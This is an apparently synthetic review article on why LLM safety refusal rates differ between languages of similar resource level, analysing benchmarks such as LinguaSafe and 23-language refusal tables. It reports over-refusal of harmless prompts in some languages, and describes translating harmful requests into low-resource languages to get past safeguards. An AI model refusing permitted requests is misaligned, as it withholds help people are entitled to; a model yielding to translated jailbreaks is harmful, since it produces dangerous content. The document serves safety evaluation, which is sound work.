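# Differences in LLM Safety Refusal Rates Between Languages with Similar Resource Levels

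## How refusal is trained and measured, and how languages are ranked by resources

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. The companies that release these models train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or making a weapon, and researchers call this behaviour refusal. A model that refuses a request in English may answer the same request in Zulu or Bengali, and since 2023 several studies have found that such failures are more common in languages with less digital text. Languages with about the same amount of text can also have very different refusal rates, but this pattern has received less attention. Judging it requires knowing how models are trained to refuse, how researchers measure refusal and, above all, what they mean when they call two languages similar in resources.

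### From pretraining to refusal

Training begins with pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model acquires grammar, factual knowledge and some command of every language that appears often enough in the text. It learns Swahili, for example, from whatever Swahili the text contains. The proportions of the languages in the text are called the pretraining mix.

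Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which does little to make it refuse requests. Refusal comes mainly from a later stage, safety training. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) describes the usual sequence at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. People judge sample answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, which for harmful requests include refusals. Testers at the company then try to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming), and the company patches the weaknesses they find with further training or with input and output filters. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, also lists other methods, including fine-tuning directly on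 examples of safe answers and constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles replaces much of the human rating.

All of these methods need examples written in some language. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, developers designed most of the techniques and tests for well-resourced languages, particularly English. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that a model learns many languages in pretraining, but safety training does not cover them as broadly. Yong and colleagues call this "mismatched generalisation", where a model's abilities extend to a language but its safety training does not. This plausibly explains why safeguards work less well in low-resource languages than in English, but it explains much less about why they would differ between two low-resource languages. Yong and colleagues acknowledged that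 they had shown that the safeguards fail, but not why.

### Counting refusals

To measure refusal, researchers give a model a fixed set of requests and label each response as a refusal or an answer. Most studies translate English requests so that every language gets the same set, called parallel prompts. The alternatives are native prompts, which are written originally in the language being tested, and transcreation, which adapts names, places and references as well as translating the words. LinguaSafe, a benchmark covering twelve languages, combines all three. The labels come either from people or from an LLM judge, a language model instructed to do the labeling.

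In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) took harmful requests from existing English safety benchmarks and harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions, then used Google Translate to translate them into the study's other languages. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts. Three open models answered them, always choosing the most probable next token to eliminate randomness, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. It was told to count an answer as a non-refusal if it supplied any substantive part of what the user asked for, even if it opened with a warning. Garbled or irrelevant answers also counted as non-refusals unless they clearly declined.

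Such a test gives three measures. The harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The harmless refusal rate, or over-refusal, is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly declines. Selectivity is the harmful refusal rate minus the harmless refusal rate, in percentage points. A model that declined every request would have a harmful refusal rate of 100% and a selectivity of zero.

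Aziz and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, show why the subtraction matters. In Swahili, the model refused 22.9% of the harmful prompts (131 of 572) and 9.0% of the harmless ones (45 of 500), a selectivity of 13.9 points. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of the harmful prompts (249 of 572) and 39.8% of the harmless ones (199 of 500), a selectivity of 3.7 points. The model refused Yoruba prompts at almost the same rate whether or not they were harmful, yet the harmful refusal rate alone would make Yoruba look nearly twice as well protected as Swahili.

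Many studies instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a compliant answer. In English, this is roughly 100% minus the harmful refusal rate. In languages that a model handles badly, the two rates can add up to much less than 100%, because answers that neither help nor decline become common. Yong and colleagues had people label GPT-4's answers and counted these separately as unclear. With Hmong prompts, GPT-4 refused only 4.62% of the time, but 66.53% of its answers were unclear; often it only named the language or translated the request into English. With Scots Gaelic prompts, it refused 45.19% of the time, yet its attack success rate was also higher (43.08%, compared with 28.85% for Hmong), so the two measures give opposite rankings of which language is safer.

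Studies also disagree on how to count muddled answers. Under Aziz and colleagues' rules, these answers lower the refusal rate. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a benchmark of 18 languages, drops incoherent answers first, then counts every remaining answer as a success unless its judge, the safety classifier WildGuard, labels it a refusal. Deng and colleagues keep muddled answers in the total as "invalid" and report an unsafe rate, in which a harmless reply counts as safe even if it never declines the request. Each choice is defensible, but together they mean that figures for different languages from different studies may not be comparable. The problem is worst in the languages with the least text, where muddled answers are most common.

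### What makes a language "low-resource"

Ideally, researchers would rank languages by how much text in each the model was trained on, but developers seldom publish that. Most studies therefore use a stand-in, such as statistics from Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of web pages that many developers draw on for pretraining. An automatic detector that recognizes 160 languages identifies each page's main language, and the statistics give the percentage of pages in each language. Aziz and colleagues call a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. These cut-offs have become something of a convention. Deng and colleagues also use them, and took them from Lai and colleagues (2023).

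*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, lists the shares of 30 languages in a crawl from early 2026. It also sorts the languages into its own three tiers, which take into account crawl share, institutional support and digital tools. The table shows some of its figures beside the bands that the usual cut-offs would give.

| Language | Share of pages (%) | Band by the usual cut-offs | Tier in Burkert and colleagues (1 = best resourced) |
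|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | High | 1 |
| German | 5.98 | High | 1 |
| Indonesian | 1.10 | High | 2 |
| Korean | 0.84 | Medium | 1 |
| Thai | 0.37 | Medium | 2 |
| Nepali | 0.053 | Low | 2 |
| Tamil | 0.049 | Low | 2 |
| Tagalog | 0.010 | Low | 3 |
| Khmer | 0.009 | Low | 2 |
| Fijian | 0.0001 | Low | 3 |

The bands are very wide. English has about 37 times the share of text that Indonesian has, yet both are high-resource. Nepali has about 530 times the share of Fijian, yet both are low-resource. Indonesian and Korean have similar shares but fall in different bands. A difference in refusal rates between two "low-resource" languages may therefore reflect only that one has a hundred times as much text as the other.

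Burkert and colleagues made some exceptions to the cut-offs. They put Korean and Arabic in the top tier despite their modest shares, because the leading laboratories invest in those languages specifically. They put Tagalog in the bottom tier despite its roughly 80 million speakers, because much of the Philippine web is in English. They acknowledge that the line between their second and third tiers is a matter of judgement, since Khmer, Tagalog and Kyrgyz have nearly equal shares but only Khmer is in the second.

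The shares also call for some caution, since they count pages regardless of the length or quality of the text. Burkert and colleagues warn that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts such as Khmer, Assamese and Tigrinya. A developer may also use far more of a language than the public web would suggest. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, make this point about Chinese in the Qwen models, which come from a Chinese company. Still, Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the quality of models' translations into a language and the logarithm of its crawl share. That leaves roughly a quarter of the variation unexplained, in a task that depends on language ability more directly than refusal does. The logarithm reflects how many times larger one share is than another, which a three-band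 label does not show.

Crawl share measures only raw text. An older scheme by Joshi and colleagues (2020) sorts the world's languages into six classes and also counts labelled data, which is text that people have annotated with translations, categories or other information so that a model can learn a task from it. Two languages with equal amounts of web text can fall into different classes if linguists and engineers have labelled much more text in one than in the other. Labelled data is arguably more relevant to refusal than raw text, because safety training uses examples that people had to write or label, but a language may have plenty of annotated news text and no safety data.

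Swahili's resource level depends on how it is measured. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, give its crawl share as 0.0095%, a tenth of what the medium band requires, so they class it as low-resource, as do Deng and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues. Ifebi and colleagues, who use four tiers based on their view of the data available to current models, put it in the "mid-low" tier with Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian, although Indonesian's crawl share is more than a hundred times larger. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, an audit of safety data in three languages, treat Swahili as mid-resource, between Hausa and French. They know that the crawl cut-offs would place it with Hausa, but they argue that a developer looking for safety data would find a wider set of resources for Swahili.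 In their audit, Swahili fell between the other two languages on most dimensions.

These disagreements affect how to interpret the results. Ifebi and colleagues single out Swahili as an outlier within its tier. With plainly translated prompts, its attack success rate reached 96% on Qwen2.5-7B and 95% on Aya-Expanse-8B, an open multilingual model. But Swahili is a low-resource language by crawl share, and for such a language these rates are about what one would expect. Hindi's classification varies even more. Yong and colleagues class it as high-resource, Aziz and colleagues as medium, and Ifebi and colleagues as mid-low.

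### The resource gradient

The evidence that refusal is weaker in lower-resource languages dates from October 2023, when three groups published within days of each other. Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English instructions into twelve languages, then gave them to the summer 2023 version of GPT-4. The attack success rate was below 1% in English. For groups of languages, they counted an instruction as successful if it got a harmful answer in at least one language of the group. By that measure, the rate was 11% for the four high-resource languages, 22% for the four mid-resource ones and 79% for the four low-resource ones. Pooling inflates the contrast somewhat, since the highest rate for any single language was 53%, for Zulu.

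Deng and colleagues first ran a pilot of 15 prompts in 30 languages. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) gave unsafe answers about 11% of the time on average in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. They then had native speakers translate 315 prompts into nine languages, three each from the high-, medium- and low-resource bands. On this larger and more careful set, ChatGPT's unsafe rates in the three bands were 4.3%, 11.3% and 14.9%, and GPT-4's were 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. They summarized these results by saying that harmful answers are about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, a claim that has often been repeated. In the same month, Wang and colleagues released a paper, published at a conference in 2024, that introduced the XSafety benchmark. Lemofouet and colleagues report that XSafety has 28,000 annotated items in ten languages. Aziz and colleagues cite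 it among the studies that found more unsafe and more irrelevant answers to non-English prompts.

The gradient between bands is real, but in these early studies it rests on few languages, and rates vary widely within each band. Among the languages that Yong and colleagues call high-resource, Hindi's attack success rate (6.5%) was eleven times that of Italian (0.6%) and well above that of Ukrainian (2.3%), which they rank a tier lower. Bengali accounts for much of the gradient in the data of Deng and colleagues. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 28.3% in Bengali, but the other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, average about 8.3%, which is less than the medium band. For GPT-4, the low-resource average without Bengali is 8.9%, still about twice the medium figure, so the gradient remains.

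Bengali's label has also changed. When Yoo and colleagues applied the same cut-offs to the November 2024 crawl, Bengali was classed as medium-resource. Moving it to that band in the 2023 results reverses the order of the lower two bands for ChatGPT, with averages of roughly 15.6% for medium and 8.3% for low. The older crawl better reflects what a 2023 model had seen, so this is no reason to discard the original finding, but it shows how much a band's average can depend on the classification of one language.

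Marx and Dunaiski tested seven newer commercial models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, on prompts plainly translated into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. Harmful answers were rare, and only DeepSeek's model exceeded 10% in any language. However, the test used only 47 prompts, each sent as a single request, and the same models gave harmful answers far more often in longer conversations. The improvement is also smaller than Marx and Dunaiski suggest, because they compare their result with a rate of 83.49% for Swahili in 2023, which Onuoha and colleagues repeat in rounded form. That figure cannot be the rate for plain requests, which averaged 14.9% across the low band. It fits the far higher rates that Deng and colleagues recorded when they added an instruction designed to defeat the safeguards. Among open models, refusal still drops steeply in languages with fewer resources.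 In Aziz and colleagues' tests of three 2024 models in 23 languages, the average refusal rate for harmful prompts falls from 87.9% in the high band to 78.9% in the medium band and 43.9% in the low band.

The average of 43.9% hides large differences between languages, and these remain even when languages are sorted more finely by crawl share. Marx and Dunaiski give isiZulu a share of 0.0011%, and Burkert and colleagues give Guarani 0.001%, so the two languages are about as closely matched as the data allow. Yet in the 2023 GPT-4 experiment, attacks succeeded 53% of the time in isiZulu and 16% in Guarani. The refusal rates were nearly the same, at 17% and 18%, and the gap in attack success arose because GPT-4 gave far more unclear answers in Guarani. Refusal rates also vary within the low-resource group, which includes Scots Gaelic at 45%.

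## The LinguaSafe benchmark and its scores for twelve languages

A few matched pairs, such as isiZulu and Guarani, hint that languages with equal amounts of text can fare differently. Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in twelve languages with LinguaSafe, a benchmark released in August 2025, and concluded more generally that safety and helpfulness vary "even in languages with similar resource levels". Within a resource tier, scores vary widely for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o but much less for most of the other models. However, only half of each score comes from a test in which the model could refuse, and the prompts are not the same in every language.

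### What the benchmark contains

LinguaSafe has about 45,000 entries in twelve languages. Ning and colleagues sort the languages into three tiers by Common Crawl share, using the same convention as Deng and colleagues. The high tier is English, Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Czech; the medium tier is Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hungarian and Serbian; and the low tier is Malay and Bengali. The entries cover five domains of harm (crime, misuse, discrimination, privacy and property, and explicit content), divided into 23 subtypes.

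The entries combine native, translated and transcreated text. The team gathered native toxic writing from forums, social media and existing web collections, with help from native speakers, and used two safety classifiers to select the harmful material. The translated and transcreated parts start from English safety datasets. For transcreation, a language model checks and adapts each translation before human reviewers correct it. The instructions allow a transcreated prompt to be more harmful than the English original, but not less harmful.

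Each entry also has a severity level. L3 means serious crime or a high risk of harm, L2 means medium-risk malicious requests and widely recognised toxic content, and L1 means potential harm or controversy. L0 entries are harmless prompts that look risky, so they are useful for measuring over-refusal. Four language models proposed the levels, and people reviewed and corrected them. On a sample of 500 entries, these labels agreed closely with purely human ones (0.89 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement).

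*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks and gave LinguaSafe 11 points out of 18, three fewer than the two highest-scoring benchmarks. LinguaSafe earned full marks for reporting results by language and for measuring over-refusal, but none for covering dialects or mixed-language writing. Mustafa and Wu also note that LinguaSafe's harm categories still derive from Western ones.

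### How the vulnerability score works

LinguaSafe's direct test asks a model to judge prompts without answering them. Each multiple-choice question lists five prompts and asks which are unsafe. Ning and colleagues record the results in a table they call a confusion matrix, with a row for each severity level and two columns for flagged and unflagged prompts. They then reduce the table to the four outcomes of a detection test: hits, false alarms, misses and correct passes.

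The reduction counts mildly harmful prompts as partly unsafe. L3 prompts count as wholly unsafe and L0 prompts as wholly safe. A prompt at a level *s* between these counts as 1 − α(3 − *s*)/3 unsafe and the rest safe, where α is between 0 and 1. Ning and colleagues set α to 0.6. The table below applies their weights to a hypothetical model that judges ten prompts at each level.

| Level | Flagged | Not flagged | Unsafe weight | Safe weight |
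|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3 | 9 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 7 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| L1 | 5 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| L0 | 2 | 8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The weighted hits are 9 × 1 + 7 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 17.6, and the false alarms are 7 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 1 = 5.4. The same arithmetic on the unflagged prompts gives 6.4 misses and 10.6 correct passes. The F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, is 2 × 17.6 / (2 × 17.6 + 5.4 + 6.4), or 0.75. The false positive rate is 5.4 / (5.4 + 10.6), or about 34%.

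Under this weighting, a model that made no mistakes, flagging all thirty harmful prompts and none of the ten harmless (L0) ones, would still have six false alarms in the matrix, a rate of 37.5%. With five L0 prompts instead of ten, the rate would be about 55%. LinguaSafe's annotation protocol sets a minimum of 25 entries per level in each language but does not fix the proportions, so this built-in error could differ between languages.

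The indirect test comes closer to measuring refusal. The model receives prompts as ordinary requests, and a keyword filter and a small open language model check whether it declines. If the model answers a harmful prompt, OpenAI's moderation tool and other safety classifiers judge the answer. An optional penalty is zero for a refusal, the prompt's severity level for a safe answer (3 for an L3 prompt), and twice that level for an unsafe one (6 for an L3 prompt). The penalty is off by default because the extra judging is expensive, and without it the measure presumably treats safe and unsafe answers alike.

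The vulnerability score averages a recognition measure from the direct test and the unsafe rate from the indirect test, and lower scores are better. It is neither a harmful refusal rate nor an attack success rate. Ning and colleagues report relatively low unsafe rates and consistently higher direct-test figures, so the direct test's multiple-choice answers probably account for more than half of a typical score. The two tests can also give conflicting results. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, had a high unsafe rate in Korean, but its vulnerability score there (31.00) was its best in any language.

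The definition of the recognition measure is unclear. Ning and colleagues call it the "true negative rate", which normally means the share of harmless prompts that a model correctly leaves unflagged. Under that definition, a model would look more vulnerable if it correctly left more harmless prompts unflagged. A flawless model would score about 31 on the evenly mixed set above, which is worse than GPT-4o's score in any of the twelve languages. Ning and colleagues more likely meant the miss rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to flag, since they discuss high values as a weakness. The paper does not make clear which they meant, but their released code should. Under either definition, a model that flagged every prompt and refused every request would get a perfect score of zero.

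### Differences within the tiers

The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have since superseded all of them. Six are open and three (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) are closed. The table gives their vulnerability scores in the medium tier.

| Model | Arabic | Korean | Thai | Hungarian | Serbian | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.97 | 20.13 | 5.93 | 28.27 | 7.87 | 22.34 |
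| GPT-4o | 18.91 | 28.23 | 18.64 | 30.47 | 19.15 | 11.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.16 | 31.00 | 38.68 | 34.28 | 36.22 | 7.68 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 28.17 | 24.52 | 31.54 | 27.48 | 26.05 | 7.02 |
| Phi-4 | 42.46 | 37.02 | 40.89 | 36.57 | 35.88 | 6.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.23 | 21.21 | 20.63 | 26.69 | 25.95 | 6.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.48 | 34.31 | 33.63 | 30.17 | 33.00 | 4.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 33.44 | 37.08 | 37.48 | 35.70 | 33.40 | 4.08 |
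| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.92 | 31.95 | 31.91 | 31.55 | 33.87 | 2.32 |

Claude's score is nearly five times as high in Hungarian as in Thai, whereas DeepSeek-V3 performs about the same in all five languages. The remaining differences in the amount of text do not explain Claude's pattern. Korean has more than twice Thai's share of the web by Burkert and colleagues' figures, yet Claude's score in Korean is over three times worse.

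The languages with the best and worst scores also vary by model. Thai scores best among the medium-tier languages for Claude, GPT-4o and Qwen, but worst for Mistral, Llama and Gemma. Hungarian scores worst for Claude, GPT-4o and Qwen, but best for DeepSeek and Gemini. Averaged over all nine models, the five languages' scores range only from 27.9 for Serbian to 31.2 for Hungarian. The large gaps must therefore depend on the model as well as the language.

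Ning and colleagues do not report a significance test. If the 45,000 entries are divided evenly, each language has about 3,750. By a rough calculation, chance alone could then easily produce a difference of about two points between two languages with rates near 30%. DeepSeek's spread of 2.3 points is hardly larger than that, but the spreads for GPT-4o and Claude are much too large to be sampling noise.

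Claude's figures also contain an unexplained discrepancy. Ning and colleagues report scores by domain of harm as well, and say that a model's average over the domains is the same as its average over the languages. This is true for eight of the models, but Claude averages 11.98 over the domains and about 15.5 over the languages. Missing results for some combinations of language and domain could cause such a gap, but the paper does not explain it. Until someone explains the gap, GPT-4o's smaller spread is the safer evidence.

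Similar differences appear in the high tier. Claude's scores range from 6.09 in Vietnamese to 23.46 in Chinese, and GPT-4o's from 15.60 in English to 27.58 in Chinese. Mistral's scores span 12 points, mostly because its English score (17.35) is unusually good. Its other four scores are between 25.88 and 29.45. English has the lowest score for only four of the nine models, although Ning and colleagues write that most models perform significantly better in English than in other languages. The Chinese-made Qwen did better in Chinese (21.17) than in English (27.64).

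*LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), an earlier benchmark, tested 39 models on 15,000 prompts in each of five well-resourced languages: English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. It too found that a model's safety often differed considerably between languages.

The low tier has only one pair to compare, Malay and Bengali. Llama did worse in Bengali (47.02) than in Malay (33.02), as did Microsoft's Phi-4 (44.32 and 31.60). DeepSeek's and Gemini's scores in the two languages differ by less than a point, and Claude is the only model that did worse in Malay. Translation errors may account for some of the worse results in Bengali, since more of them remained in the Bengali prompts than in the Malay ones. Malay is also closely related to Indonesian, a high-resource language by crawl share, so models may be better at Malay than its own share would predict.

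Averaged over all nine models, the scores differ little between resource tiers, at 27.4 in the high tier, 29.1 in the medium and 30.3 in the low. This gradient depends on placing Bengali in the low tier, but newer crawl figures put it in the medium tier. Moving it there raises the medium average to 29.7 and leaves only Malay in the low tier, with 27.9. LinguaSafe is therefore weak evidence for the resource gradient and somewhat better evidence that individual models depart from it.

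### Harmless prompts in Arabic and Thai

Claude had lower vulnerability scores in Arabic and Thai than in English (13.95), but Ning and colleagues' charts also show high oversensitivity for Claude in both languages. LinguaSafe's oversensitivity rate is the average of the false positive rate in the direct test and the share of harmless prompts refused in the indirect test. At least part of Claude's apparent safety in Arabic and Thai therefore came from treating more prompts as dangerous, whether they were or not. Qwen2.5's Yoruba results in Aziz and colleagues' tests followed the same pattern.

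Ning and colleagues suggest that Claude's safety training may have lacked borderline examples in Arabic and Thai. Such examples are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Without them, a model might learn to refuse harmless requests because they contain certain words or topics. This explanation is plausible, but Ning and colleagues did not examine Claude's training data. Claude also scored below its English level in Vietnamese, Russian and Serbian, and a full explanation would have to cover those languages too.

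The direct test's built-in false alarms also complicate the finding. A language with more L1 and L2 entries, or fewer L0 ones, would show higher oversensitivity even if the model judged every prompt correctly. The indirect test avoids this because it counts actual refusals of harmless prompts. Reporting the two tests separately would show how much of the Arabic and Thai result comes from such refusals. Mustafa and Wu still call LinguaSafe's treatment of oversensitivity the most comprehensive in their review, in which only five of 27 safety benchmarks measured over-refusal systematically.

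*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) suggests that over-refusal outside English does not always bring better protection. It compared models with and without safety training in English and five other languages. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, chose the more useful of the two models' answers to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The "safety cost" is how often it preferred the model without safety training. Most of the non-English languages had a higher safety cost than English, and in a substantial portion of these cases safety training had also produced a smaller gain in safety. Claude's Arabic and Thai results, by contrast, look more like a trade of helpfulness for safety.

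### Different prompts in different languages

LinguaSafe's languages are hard to compare, mainly because their prompts differ. A Hungarian prompt taken from a local forum has no Thai counterpart, and the team drew on each country's laws and customs when writing prompts about crime. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), a study of how similar different models' answers are, has the same problem. It used prompts that people had written in their own languages, and it warns that comparisons between languages then mix the effect of the language with the effect of its prompts and topics.

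Some of LinguaSafe's methods could have made the prompts harder in one language than another. The classifiers that filtered the native text may detect only blatant harm in languages where they work poorly, leaving unusually easy prompts. Transcreation could make a prompt more harmful than its original, and reviewers may have taken this further in some languages than in others. The balance of domains probably matters less, because the matching averages for eight of the models suggest that each domain counts equally towards a language's score, however many entries it has.

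Dataset quality can matter more than resource level. Mustafa and Wu cite a set of hate speech detection competitions in which the best system did better in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India with very little digital text, than in English (F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.81). The organisers partly attribute this to how the datasets were built. Annotators had agreed with each other far more often on the Bodo examples, which were also easier on average. Like these competitions, LinguaSafe's direct test measures classification.

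The scores give mixed evidence on whether the prompts were harder in some languages. Claude and GPT-4o come from different companies, yet both do badly in Hungarian, Korean and Chinese, and their scores across the twelve languages have a correlation of about 0.72. This shared weakness could come from harder prompts in those languages or, equally, from similar gaps in the two companies' training data. Harder prompts alone would not explain why Hungarian was the best medium-tier language for DeepSeek and Gemini.

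The LinguaSafe results also do not show how current models behave. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives separate results for more than twenty languages, including Hungarian, Korean and Serbian, for open models such as Apertus and Olmo. Additional multilingual safety training changed those results much more in some languages than in others, so retraining a model may change the differences between languages without removing them.

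## Refusal rates for the same prompts in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues used the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in every language, which LinguaSafe did not. Refusal rates still differed by as much as 39 percentage points within a single resource tier.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier version of the prompts, called PolyRefuse, in 14 languages. Yoruba was the only low-tier language among them. Aziz and colleagues added nine languages, five of them low-tier, so their data allow comparisons within that tier. They tested Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, Gemma-2-9B from Google and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

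### Rates by language

Each cell in the table gives the harmful refusal rate, then the harmless refusal rate, in per cent.

| Tier | Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | English | 89.5 / 0.4 | 97.9 / 2.0 | 92.7 / 0.4 |
| High | German | 87.2 / 1.0 | 95.5 / 1.2 | 81.3 / 0.2 |
| High | French | 85.1 / 1.0 | 95.3 / 1.6 | 90.7 / 0.6 |
| High | Spanish | 85.7 / 1.2 | 94.2 / 1.4 | 87.9 / 0.4 |
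| High | Italian | 87.2 / 1.2 | 95.6 / 1.4 | 87.4 / 0.6 |
| High | Dutch | 85.3 / 1.0 | 95.3 / 1.0 | 88.3 / 1.2 |
| High | Polish | 87.6 / 0.8 | 94.9 / 1.8 | 80.6 / 0.4 |
| High | Russian | 86.4 / 0.8 | 94.2 / 2.0 | 86.9 / 0.8 |
| High | Chinese | 81.3 / 0.4 | 92.1 / 2.0 | 82.0 / 0.6 |
| High | Japanese | 80.8 / 0.8 | 89.7 / 2.4 | 57.0 / 0.6 |
| High | *Average* | 85.6 / 0.9 | 94.5 / 1.7 | 83.5 / 0.6 |
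| Medium | Arabic | 82.5 / 1.0 | 93.5 / 2.8 | 79.7 / 1.8 |
| Medium | Korean | 77.3 / 1.4 | 88.3 / 1.6 | 50.5 / 0.0 |
| Medium | Thai | 81.5 / 1.2 | 92.8 / 2.4 | 71.3 / 1.6 |
| Medium | Greek | 76.6 / 5.2 | 94.4 / 0.4 | 75.2 / 0.4 |
| Medium | Hebrew | 69.6 / 3.4 | 93.5 / 0.8 | 76.6 / 1.8 |
| Medium | Hindi | 66.3 / 3.4 | 92.7 / 1.4 | 67.0 / 1.2 |
| Medium | Persian | 67.0 / 2.0 | 92.3 / 1.6 | 68.0 / 0.8 |
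| Medium | *Average* | 74.4 / 2.5 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 |
| Low | Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
| Low | Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |
| Low | Burmese | 29.5 / 8.4 | 54.9 / 3.8 | 40.2 / 8.0 |
| Low | Khmer | 31.1 / 7.0 | 74.3 / 5.4 | 44.8 / 5.2 |
| Low | Sinhala | 41.4 / 11.6 | 67.0 / 5.8 | 40.9 / 4.8 |
| Low | Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |
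| Low | *Average* | 28.8 / 13.5 | 70.3 / 10.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 |

The average refusal rate across the three models falls from 87.9% in the high tier to 78.9% in the medium tier and 43.9% in the low tier, so most of the drop is between medium and low. Gemma's rate falls by only 2 points from high to medium, then by another 22 from medium to low. Qwen's falls by 11 points and then 46.

Llama has the widest gap in the high tier, refusing 92.7% of the harmful prompts in English and 57.0% in Japanese. Its refusal rate in Japanese is lower than in every medium-tier language except Korean. Part of the shortfall may come from indirect refusals in Japanese and Korean that the judge counted as answers. In the medium tier, Qwen refused 82.5% in Arabic but 66.3% in Hindi, while Gemma refused about 93% in both.

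Refusal rates vary most in the low-resource tier, where each model refuses most often in a different language. Qwen's rate ranges from 4.4% in Amharic to 43.5% in Yoruba, Llama's from 9.8% in Amharic to 44.8% in Khmer, and Gemma's from 54.9% in Burmese to 86.2% in Swahili.

Amharic and Yoruba have very little web text. *UnifiedCrawl* (2024) reports that each makes up less than 0.004% of a 2023 Common Crawl dataset. That figure is an upper limit, so one language could have several times as much text as the other. But a difference in quantity alone would not explain why Qwen and Llama refused more harmful prompts in Yoruba while Gemma refused more in Amharic.

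Wang and colleagues' earlier results can be used to check the findings for the 14 languages that both studies cover. They gave harmful prompts to the same three models, but translated the answers back into English and used WildGuard as the judge. The refusal rates differ considerably between the studies. Wang and colleagues measured a rate of 75.0% for Llama in Japanese and only 26.0% for Qwen in Yoruba. In both studies, however, all three models have their lowest rate in Yoruba, followed by Korean and then Japanese.

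### How much of the variation the tiers explain

A variance decomposition shows how well the tiers predict these rates. It adds up each language's squared distance from the overall average, then splits the total into differences between the tiers and differences within them. Qwen's average harmful refusal rate over all 23 languages is 67.4%. The part between the tiers is

10 × (85.6 − 67.4)² + 7 × (74.4 − 67.4)² + 6 × (28.8 − 67.4)² ≈ 12,600

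where 10, 7 and 6 are the numbers of languages in the tiers. The languages' squared distances from their own tier's average add up to about 1,350. The tiers thus account for 12,600 out of 13,950, or 90% of the variance. The table gives the same calculation for all three models, with and without the low tier.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between tiers, all 23 languages | 90% | 80% | 80% |
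| Variance between tiers, 17 high- and medium-tier languages | 60% | 19% | 34% |
| Standard deviation across those 17 languages (points) | 7.1 | 2.2 | 11.5 |

The 90% figure means that guessing each language's rate from its tier's average would produce 90% less squared error than guessing 67.4% every time. It does not mean the amount of text causes 90% of the differences, since low-tier languages may also have less safety data or poorer tokenisation. Much of the figure comes from the six low-tier languages, whose rates are so far below the rest that they contribute about 71% of Qwen's between-tier total.

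Without those six languages, the tiers predict much less, for reasons that vary by model. Gemma has little variation left to predict, since it refused between 88% and 98% of harmful prompts in all 17 remaining languages. Its 19% is also weak evidence of any tier effect, because by a rough calculation, randomly dividing the 17 languages into groups of ten and seven would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

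Llama's 34% reflects larger differences, but leaving out Japanese and Korean raises the figure to about 71%, so the difference between the high and medium tiers is fairly regular for most of the other languages. Qwen's 60% suggests that the tiers still matter near the top, although Arabic and Thai score much closer to Chinese and Japanese than to Hindi and Persian.

Low-tier languages can also differ widely from one another even when the overall percentage is high. The six low-tier languages account for three-quarters of the variation within tiers in Qwen and nearly nine-tenths in Gemma. A language's place in the low tier is therefore a good reason to expect a lower refusal rate, but it does not reliably indicate how low that rate will be.

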